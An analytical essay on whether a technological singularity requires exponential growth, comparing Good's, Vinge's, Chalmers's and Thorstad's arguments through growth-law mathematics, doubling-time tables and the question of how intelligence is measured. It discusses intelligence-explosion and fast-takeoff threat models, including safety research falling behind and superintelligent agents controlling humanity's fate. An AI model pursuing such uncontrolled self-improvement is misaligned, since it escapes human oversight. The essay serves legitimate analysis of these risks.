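# Does a technological singularity need exponential self-improvement?

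## The self-improvement argument and the growth curves it uses

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become able to design better machines than people can, and the machines that follow far exceed human intelligence. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Most people now encounter it as the claim that intelligence, or the ability to design intelligent systems, would grow exponentially and so exceed human abilities. Critics often respond that no such exponential growth will occur. Both sides therefore assume that the argument needs exponential growth. Checking that assumption requires the argument itself and a little mathematics of growth.

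### Good's argument

The argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any human. It should therefore be able to improve on the work of the people who designed it. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

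Good left the repetition implicit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the process, describes it explicitly. A first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including building AI. Later writers often call this loop recursive self-improvement. Forethought uses the term even for cases where humans still do nearly all the work, or where the gains soon fizzle out.

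Good's argument doesn't specify a growth curve. Suppose each machine in the series gets a score for its ability. The scores might rise by the same amount each time (100, 110, 120, 130) or by the same percentage (100, 110, 121, 133), which is exponential growth per generation. Or each gain might be half the one before (100, 110, 115, 117.5), so that no machine ever reaches 120. All three patterns fit the words "even better machines". The last hardly fits "left far behind", so Good must have assumed that the gains would not shrink so quickly, but he did not say how large they would be or why.

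The argument also has no timescale. Only the word "explosion" suggests speed, and one round of self-improvement could take an afternoon or ten years. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but it concerned when the explosion would start and had no bearing on how fast it would then go.

### What "singularity" came to mean

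Good's passage does not use the word "singularity", which comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity passes every finite limit. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the example of 1/x, which grows beyond any bound as x shrinks towards zero. People have applied the word to human history since at least 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress. In Ulam's account, progress kept accelerating and appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

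The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" among futurists and changed its emphasis. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself thought the essential thing was the creation of intelligence greater than human. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is a claim about the limits of prediction, and *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) illustrates it by saying that events after that point are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. A singularity in this sense doesn't require any particular growth curve, because a single machine sufficiently more intelligent than us would be enough, however it was developed.

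Vinge's 1993 essay also refers to "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but it has no equation, and he seems to have used "exponential" in the everyday sense of very fast. He expected new minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". If each generation adds the same percentage while the wait between generations keeps shrinking, the growth is faster than exponential.

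Exponential growth is central to Kurzweil's account of the singularity. He described the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", when technology would appear to be expanding at infinite speed, though he added that the growth rates would "remain finite". He claimed that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year, and that the rate of exponential growth was itself rising because cheaper technology attracts more money for research. The growth he described is therefore faster than a plain exponential.

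By the time the philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg surveyed the literature, the word had nine meanings. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists them as follows:

- accelerating change, whether exponential or faster;
- technology that speeds up the development of further technology;
- an intelligence explosion, in Good's sense;
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route;
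- a prediction horizon, as in Vinge;
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation;
- a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection brings both larger payoffs and more instability until a crisis forces a change;
- an inflexion point, where growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow down;
- infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time.

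Sandberg's major groupings are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible. The possible exception was Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which an infinite amount of information accumulates in a collapsing universe. Sandberg complained that the name had still done harm, because some readers assumed that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismissed the subject as unphysical.

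These meanings often appear together, but one can apply without another. Sandberg gives a simple model in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and still passes the fixed human level, so superintelligence emerges without an explosion.

A dispute on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows how easily the meanings of "singularity" get mixed. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten, a self-described sceptic, took the theory to be fundamentally a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence. A reader, Michael Morehouse, replied that neither Good nor Vinge seemed to have included exponential growth in their definitions. Morehouse was right about the definitions, but Felten still had a point, because "far behind" describes a distance, and how soon machines cover it depends on how fast they improve.

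### A growth law with one adjustable exponent

Most attempts to make the loop precise start from one equation:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is the level of whatever is improving. Choosing what A should represent is a hard problem, and the equation doesn't help with it. The term dA/dt is the rate at which A rises at a given moment, and the constant k sets the general pace. The growth exponent p describes the feedback, or how strongly the rate of improvement responds to the level already reached. With p = 0, a better system improves no faster than a worse one. In general, doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^p, which raises it by about 41 percent with p = 1/2, doubles it with p = 1, and quadruples it with p = 2. Sandberg writes the exponent as φ, and Forethought writes it as r.

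Imagine a laboratory whose AI system stands at level 1 today, and let k be 0.1 per year. Whatever the exponent, the laboratory begins by adding a tenth of a unit per year. The equation then has these solutions, with t in years:

- p = 0 gives A = 1 + 0.1t, a straight line.
- p = 1/2 gives A = (1 + 0.05t)², a quadratic curve.
- p = 1 gives A = e^(0.1t), an exponential.
- p = 2 gives A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), a hyperbola.

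| Years from now | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 50 | 6 | 12.25 | 148 | – |
| 100 | 11 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

During the first five years, an observer with noisy measurements could easily confuse the first three columns. By year 100, they differ by a factor of thousands.

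In the quadratic column, growth speeds up in absolute terms but slows in percentage terms. The laboratory adds 0.1 units per year at the start and 0.6 units per year a century later, while its percentage growth rate falls from 10 percent a year to under 2 percent. Someone who says that AI progress is "accelerating" may mean either quantity, but growth is exponential or faster only if the percentage rate stays constant or rises. Quadratic growth also passes every level eventually, but the laboratory needs about 612 years to reach level 1,000, which exponential growth reaches in 69.

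With p = 2 the curve has a vertical asymptote at year 10, so the level passes every finite value before that date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Any exponent above 1 produces one sooner or later. For a laboratory that starts at level 1, the date is 1/((p − 1)·k) years away. With an exponent of 1.1 it is a hundred years away, and for the first decade that curve barely differs from the exponential (2.87 against 2.72 at year 10). Within this family of equations, exponential growth is the exact boundary between curves that stay finite forever and curves that do not. The boundary is less sharp outside the family, where some growth laws eventually exceed every exponential without ever reaching infinity.

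Some economists have rejected such equations because of the asymptote. According to Sandberg, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen hold that a plausible law for the growth of knowledge must never produce infinite knowledge in finite time, and must not have knowledge start from zero at a finite date in the past. The first condition rules out exponents above 1 and the second rules out exponents below 1, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that no abstract model has to hold for all time, which seems to me the stronger position.

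 Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity contain singularities too, and physicists read them as marks of where the theory stops applying.

Forethought takes the same view of AI, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Some factor the model leaves out would become dominant before the asymptote. A hyperbola could still be the best description of growth until then, and because the curve is so steep near its end, capability could rise by a very large amount in a short time. The dispute is therefore over whether p exceeds 1 for a while.

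### Doubling time

The easiest way to tell these curves apart is to ask how long each doubling takes. A bank balance that grows at 1 percent a year doubles in about 70 years, to use an example from CITP's post, and an economy that grows at 3 percent doubles in about 23. Exponential growth means that this doubling time never changes. For the imaginary laboratory with p = 1 it is 6.9 years, whether the system is going from level 1 to 2 or from a million to two million. The other exponents behave differently:

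| Years needed to go from | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 2 to 4 | 20 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 40 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 1.25 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before it. With p = 2 that factor is one half, and the doubling times of 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on add up to ten years. Infinitely many doublings fit into that decade, which is why the curve has a vertical asymptote.

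An exponential cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however steep it is. Each doubling takes the same time, so only a finite number of doublings fit before any given date. A quantity that doubles every month doubles 120 times in ten years and grows to about 10^36 times its starting level, which is enormous but still finite.

For the same reason, an exponential has no "nearly vertical phase" of its own. On a 100-year chart, the laboratory's exponential looks flat at year 50, where it has reached less than 1 percent of its final height, but on a 50-year chart it looks nearly vertical at the same point. Where the curve looks vertical depends on where the chart ends. Kurzweil can answer that he was describing how growth appears to people with limited minds, who can absorb only so much change in a year. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the singularity depend on the people watching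 the curve as well as on the curve itself.

Felten concluded that a literal singularity would need doubling times that shrink to zero, and he saw no theoretical basis for expecting this. He added that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under the post, saying that human population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. Christiano did not expect growth rates to rise forever either, but he argued that they could rise a long way first and that most people would call the result a singularity.

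Whether self-improving AI would follow any of these curves depends on what conclusion the growth has to support, what A measures, whether the equation suits the feedback, how long each cycle takes, and how much improvement the research produces. It also depends on which inputs don't improve, the additional feedback loops through chips and the economy, where growth would stop, and how well the curve fits the historical and current record.

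## State which conclusion the growth is meant to support

Someone who says that self-improving machines would leave people far behind may be making any of three claims. The mildest is that machines will eventually be far more capable than any human. A stronger claim is that this will happen within months or years of the first machine that can do AI research as well as people can. The most extreme is that capability will become infinite at some finite date. A growth curve that easily supports one of these claims may not support another.

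The mildest claim, that AI will eventually pass some given level, can hold even if growth is very slow. If dA/dt = k·A^p, the level A eventually passes every finite value, whatever the exponent p. For example, if p = −1, doubling the level halves the rate of improvement. A laboratory that started at level 1 and at first gained a tenth of a unit per year would still reach level 100, after about 50,000 years. Growth could even stop for good, as long as it stopped above the level in question.

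A deadline sets a minimum average pace but doesn't determine the shape of the growth curve. Only the claim that growth reaches infinity requires a particular shape. To get from level 1 to level 100 by a thirty-year deadline, a laboratory could add 3.3 units every year, grow by about 17 percent a year, or barely improve for 29 years and make nearly all its progress in the last.

| Conclusion | What the curve must do | Exponents that allow it |
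|---|---|---|
| Machines far beyond humans at some time | Pass a fixed level | Any |
| The same within months or years | Pass that level before the deadline | Any, if k is large enough |
| Infinite capability | Pass every level before some date | Only p above 1 |

### A premise-by-premise argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the mildest claim its most careful defence, with a loose deadline attached. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

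1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but he does not rely on it.

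Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it much faster. The evolutionary argument turned out to be weaker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve extremely rarely, and that we would find ourselves among the cases where it did evolve, however rare they were. Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to them and other commentators.

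The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. If they use a method that is easy to improve, such as a learning algorithm, a better version should soon yield AI+. Brain emulation isn't obviously such a method, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers answers that emulated researchers, running fast or in large numbers, would help find a method that is easy to improve.

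The third premise involves growth, and he proves it by mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that each system AIₙ can and does create a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ. Then the systems' intelligence eventually exceeds any given level, including that of AI++.

For each machine to do this, extra intelligence has to bring extra design capacity. Chalmers's version of this assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design must be at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best its designer could have produced.

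### How much growth the induction needs

The induction works whether the step δ is a fixed amount or a fixed ratio. A series that starts at level 1 and gains 0.1 per generation reaches level 100 after 990 generations, while one that gains 10 percent per generation takes 49. Chalmers suggests using a ratio and defining superintelligence as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred, to answer anyone who doubts that many small steps add up to a large one.

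The thesis doesn't have to hold forever either. He lets the reader restrict it to one class of systems, one step size and a limited number of generations, such as 100. With 10 percent steps, 49 successful generations are enough, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the fiftieth.

Shrinking steps are the danger. If a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then to 2.5 percent and so on, the series never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting level. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of this kind converges to a limit, so that the argument was unsound. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule such a series out, since every step must be at least δ. That rescues the logic, but McDermott can still ask why anyone should expect the steps to stay that large. (Steps can shrink slowly and still add up without limit. Gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5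 percent and so on do so, but they need something like 10^20 generations to reach level 100.)

The number n in this argument counts generations, and a generation can take any length of time. Ten percent per generation is exponential growth per year only if every generation takes equally long. Three possible timetables for the same 49 steps show how little the induction settles:

- If every generation takes a year, level 100 arrives after 49 years, and growth is exponential in time.
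- If the first takes one year, the second two years and the third three, it arrives after 1,225 years, and growth is slower than any exponential.
- If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, it arrives in just under two years.

All three end in AI++. Chalmers acknowledges that the induction leaves out the words "soon after". He restores them by separately assuming that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. His argument therefore requires enough steps that don't shrink in size, and a short enough wait for each, but it doesn't require growth to be exponential over time.

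The conclusion would be fairly unremarkable without its deadline. The economist Robin Hanson complained that it was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway if they continued long enough. Chalmers answered that IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade, a rate that would add 90 points in 300 years. That gain might bring people to the level of AI+, but it would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

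The argument depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers defends only briefly. He argues that small differences in design capacity seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who was not very different from the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. He also lists ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, the gains might shrink, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that the thesis may have held at some moments in the history of computing but denies that it would continue to hold through a long process of self-improvement.

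At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher put a parody of Good's argument to Chalmers that shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. The parody defines a superteacher as someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The wording closely matches Good's, yet few people expect a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that the proportionality thesis fails here because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to explain why machine design is different, and Chalmers concedes that he has no knockdown argument. He thought that the success of his case might depend largely on this thesis,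 and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Some of the most dramatic timetables come from a different process, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose that processor speeds double every two years, and that human-level AI systems take over designing processors. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run on chips that are twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into four years.

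In the growth law, this is p = 2 with A as processing speed, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The designers need not become more intelligent. A machine could run a million times faster than a person while having only thoughts that a person could have had. Conversely, each generation could be more intelligent than the last but take just as long to build. Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent, though he thinks they work particularly well together.

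In his combined example, a machine takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If this continues indefinitely, both speed and intelligence become infinite within four years. But after ten generations, a day and a half before the four years end, the newest machine is 1,024 times as fast as the first and only 2.6 times as intelligent. A hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations, and the 49th finishes less than a millionth of a second before the end.

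No one can build a machine in a millionth of a second, so suppose each generation takes at least a day. Growth no longer reaches infinity, but intelligence still reaches a hundred times its starting level about five weeks after the four-year mark. If the generations didn't speed up, the same 49 would take 98 years. The conclusion that machines would be far ahead within years therefore depends heavily on the acceleration and hardly at all on growth reaching infinity.

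Chalmers says that a singularity in the strict sense requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity, which the laws of physics rule out. He uses the word more loosely, for any intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion. But he thinks speed alone would still matter. His example is a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Even if its ideas were no cleverer than theirs, he would place it at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

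### A stricter definition

Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the singularity hypothesis, makes accelerating growth part of its definition. Following an earlier collection of essays, he defines any such hypothesis as a claim that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and the discontinuity comes when agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people have control over what happens to humanity.

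"Accelerate" can refer to absolute or relative (percentage) growth, and he notes that exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. He considers exponential growth a very strong assumption, but argues that it is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years.

For this reason, Thorstad says, most authors have something faster in mind, and the most common model is hyperbolic growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The first doubling takes more than two fifths of that time. Thorstad also stresses that the growth must be sustained, since many things grow rapidly for a while and then level off.

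His figures are right, but they reflect the pace of growth more than the shape of the curve. Growth at 2 percent a year is slow because the rate is low. An exponential that doubled every month would reach a thousandfold increase in ten months, well ahead of Bostrom's hyperbola. A hyperbola can also be slow. With p = 2 and a first doubling that takes 200 years, a thousandfold increase takes almost 400 years, longer than at a steady 2 percent.

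The definition also affects what a successful objection would prove. If someone shows that growth in machine intelligence will not accelerate, the singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad defines it, is false. Chalmers's conclusion could still be true, because a long series of equal steps at regular intervals would be enough. To refute Chalmers's conclusion too, a critic has to show that the steps would run out, shrink or take too long.

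### What "downhill" can mean

People often picture self-improvement as a downhill slide that gets easier the further it goes. This picture could describe either absolute or relative growth.

Accelerating growth may mean that each gain of a fixed size comes sooner than the last, so that going from level 3 to level 4 takes less time than going from 2 to 3. In the growth law, this happens whenever p is above 0. It may instead mean that each doubling comes sooner than the last, so that going from 4 to 8 takes less time than going from 2 to 4. This requires p above 1. An AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a fast takeoff in this second sense, in which capabilities might double every month, then every week, then every day.

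Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Successive gains of a fixed size do come faster, but this is also true whenever the growth rate is proportional to the current level raised to a power between 0 and 1. The phrase "exponential downhill slide" is therefore wrong if progress is measured in doublings, and if it is measured in fixed gains, the slide doesn't require exponential growth.

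When a ball rolls from rest down a straight, frictionless ramp, the distance it covers grows more slowly than an exponential. Its speed is proportional to the square root of that distance, which is the growth law with p = 1/2. Each metre takes less time than the one before, but each doubling of the distance takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

Much of the argument about self-improvement has still been about exponentials. The computer scientist Aaron Roth wrote in 2018 that, as far as he could tell, the possibility of an exponential intelligence explosion was the main argument for already worrying about superintelligent AI. He then used a simple model to argue that even mild diminishing returns would prevent one. A commenter replied that few people concerned with AI safety believed in exponential growth. Most of them expected growth to be faster than that, and Roth's own model produced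 an exact exponential only if p was exactly 1, not 0.99 or 1.01. Another reader rejected Roth's premise, arguing that the reasons to start work early are that making AI safe is hard, that nobody knows how long it will take, and that superintelligence may arrive with little warning.

Roth had some excuse, because the popular account he was answering calls the feedback loop exponential, even though its numbers don't fit exponential growth. In that account, breakthroughs initially come about every nine days, and each makes the system 10 percent faster. If the waits between breakthroughs shrink accordingly, infinitely many breakthroughs fit into about a hundred days, and the speed follows a hyperbola with p = 2.

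The reply corrects Roth about what proponents expect, but it doesn't show that they are right to expect it. His point about diminishing returns is a bigger problem for someone whose conclusion needs p to be 1 or more than for someone whose conclusion needs only continued gains of a fixed size.

### One laboratory, three exponents

Suppose the imaginary laboratory now has a fixed stock of chips, and A measures its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it needs to reach a given level of AI performance. Its AI systems do the research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 8 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before.

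| Months needed for | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first doubling | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The tenth doubling alone | 28 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Ten doublings in all (about 1,000-fold) | 161 | 80 | 46 |
| Twenty doublings in all (about a million-fold) | 807 | 160 | 58 |
| Every finite level | never | never | 62 |

Each figure in the ten-doubling row is the sum of a geometric series. With p = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so the first ten take 8 + 6.96 + 6.06 + … ≈ 46 months. The total never exceeds 62 months, however many doublings follow, which makes this the only column with a finite-time singularity. With p = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, so the total grows without limit.

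Whether the laboratory "explodes" depends on the claim being made. Only p = 1.2 produces a thousandfold gain within five years. The exponential also does so within seven years, and all three cases do within fourteen, including the one in which every doubling is slower than the last. All three also accelerate, in the sense that each further gain of a fixed size takes less time than the one before.

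Here too, it would be hard to tell from the early record which column the laboratory was in, because three doublings take 28 months with p = 0.8, 24 with p = 1 and 21 with p = 1.2.

### A constant speed-up

Progress could also become dangerous without any change in the exponent. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. His study *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* still counts AI that only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor as recursive self-improvement, and it gives several reasons why faster progress could be extremely dangerous.

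Suppose the factor is ten and the laboratory's growth is exponential. Efficiency now doubles every 24 days instead of every 8 months, but its growth is still exponential. It rises about 33,000-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. One reason Ord gives is that AI capabilities might speed up relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. If the laboratory's safety team works no faster than before, it has 8 months instead of 80 to keep up with a thousandfold gain.

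Another reason is that a speed-up widens the gap between rivals. Before it, a competitor six months behind a laboratory on the same curve had a system about 1.7 times less efficient. After both speed up tenfold, the same six-month lag makes the competitor's system about 180 times less efficient, and Ord warns that a wider gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Larger jumps between successive models would also deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

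Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, an influential forecast of automated AI research, describes an explosion of roughly this size. It puts the trend in algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude per year, or a doubling roughly every seven months, and predicts that automated researchers could bring gains of five or more orders of magnitude in a single year. The essay presents this tenfold speed-up as only an acceleration of the existing trend. Whether a very large number of automated researchers would multiply progress by ten depends on how much their extra work would yield.

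For a deadline of a few years, the multiplier can matter more than the exponent. With p = 0.8 and a tenfold speed-up, the laboratory gets its thousandfold gain in 16 months. With p = 1.2 and no speed-up, the same gain takes 46 months, even though this curve leads to a singularity. The p = 1.2 curve moves ahead only later, reaching a millionfold gain in 58 months, compared with 81 months for the sped-up curve.

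## Choose the quantity that is supposed to grow

Suppose the imaginary laboratory builds five AI systems, one a year, and everyone agrees that each is more intelligent than the one before. This agreement only establishes their order, so one observer could number the systems 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and report linear growth, while another could number them 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and report exponential growth. Nothing about the systems would show which observer was right. The claim that intelligence grows exponentially therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for measuring intelligence.

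A more familiar complaint is that nobody agrees on what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for instance, thinks it is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system that needs less data to master a game is more intelligent than one that plays equally well after more training. In his paper for Forethought, Ord points out that even people who agreed on how to rank every AI system would still need a rule for turning the ranks into numbers. He thinks far fewer writers have noticed this second problem.

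### Three descriptions of the same chess games

Chess players do have a numerical scale. Under the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points, with one point for a win and half for a draw. A player with a 100-point lead should take 64 percent of them. The same predictions follow if each player has a "strength" instead, and the ratio of two strengths gives the odds, meaning the number of points one player takes for each point the other takes. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, apart from some constants:

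odds = 10^(rating difference / 400)

Felten put the historical improvement of chess programs at about 50 Elo points a year. A program that starts level with a fixed opponent and improves at that pace would have this record:

| Years | Rating lead | Odds | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

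All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line while the odds rise exponentially, doubling every 2.4 years. The share of the points hardly changes after year 16, so by that measure progress appears to have almost stopped.

### Exponential inputs and linear results

In his second post for CITP, Felten used chess ratings to argue against the intelligence explosion. He noted that computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year for decades and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace, yet Elo ratings had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years. He suggested that designing machines might be like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its design performance. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence at time T would grow roughly as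 T log T, only slightly faster than linearly.

If the laboratory's system improves at a rate of 0.1·(1 + log A) units per year, where log is the natural logarithm, it would reach about level 35 after a century. Linear growth would take it to 11, and exponential growth to about 22,000. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know it, because computer scientists know that extra computation helps only slowly with some problems. He thought this left Good's supporters with the burden of proof.

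Thorstad makes a similar argument from more examples. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved linearly. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He says anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what "intelligence" means and why such a large increase in it should bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

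Some of Felten's readers replied that linear growth in Elo was really exponential growth in quality. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten called the exponentiated rating "ExpElo" and agreed that it makes exactly the same predictions as Elo. Exponentiating a measure that grows linearly produces one that grows exponentially, and taking logarithms does the reverse. He still thought Elo was the natural measure for chess, because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation groups players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

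That is a good reason to use Elo to describe chess players, but it has no bearing on how fast a machine designer would improve its successors. Another reader, Sami Liedes, objected that only the order of the players was real and any number attached to it arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably true of chess, but said that other tasks had a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Even there, the choice of scale affects whether progress seems to slow. When accuracy rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, the gains shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9, but errors become ten times rarer at each step.

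In his Forethought paper, Ord regards player strength as more fundamental than its logarithm, and says that chess progress reported in a headline as linear could equally have been reported as exponential. This undercuts the word "linear" in both objections. Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power depends on the choice of scale as much as the claim he attacks does.

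Part of the objection still holds, because growth in transistor counts is not in itself growth in intelligence on any scale. Thorstad can reasonably ask for a better measure, and he wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible one that showed consistent exponential growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a candidate soon afterwards, the time horizon, but this measure raises the same question about scale.

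Chess still shows diminishing returns when progress is measured in odds instead of Elo. A gain of 50 Elo points a year raised the odds by 33 percent annually, while computing power grew by 60 percent. The odds therefore rose roughly as computing power to the power 0.6, or to a lower power if better algorithms also count as an input. If machine design worked like that, the growth exponent p would be about 0.6, and the level would grow roughly as T^2.5. In the long run, that is much faster than T log T but slower than any exponential.

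Neither Elo nor odds has any known connection with the speed of AI research, so chess can't settle the matter. It would be better to measure something that the feedback loop uses. A commenter under *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, agreed with him that intelligence is too loose a concept to support a tight argument, but thought the strongest arguments avoid it by counting research labour. If AI research lowers the price of work equivalent to one researcher-year fast enough, the commenter argued, the amount of research could grow hyperbolically, and intelligence would then rise rapidly by any measure. The commenter conceded that this wouldn't prove machines would be orders of magnitude smarter than people, but thought that orders of magnitude more intellectual labour would still matter a great deal.

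### What a change of scale leaves alone

A short calculation shows which features of a growth curve depend on the scale. Suppose A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, and let B = log A. Then

dB/dt = (1/A)·dA/dt = k

B rises at a constant rate, which means A grows exponentially. If B grew exponentially, A would grow as the exponential of an exponential.

A finite-time singularity is harder to remove. With p = 2, the laboratory's level reaches infinity at year 10, and so does its logarithm:

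| Years from now | A | B = log A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 4.61 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| 10 | no finite value | no finite value |

B grows far more slowly, but it also passes every finite level before year 10. For example, it passes 50 when A passes e^50, which happens before year 10. Forethought calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one on the same date, though growth before that date may be exponential, faster or slower depending on the measure.

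Raising A to a power is a milder change of scale. If C = A^q, with q above 0, then C obeys the same kind of growth law with the exponent 1 + (p − 1)/q. If the exponent for A is 2, it is 3 for the square root of A and 1.5 for the square of A. An exponent is therefore of little use unless the measure is also given, although raising A to a positive power can't move the exponent from one side of 1 to the other.

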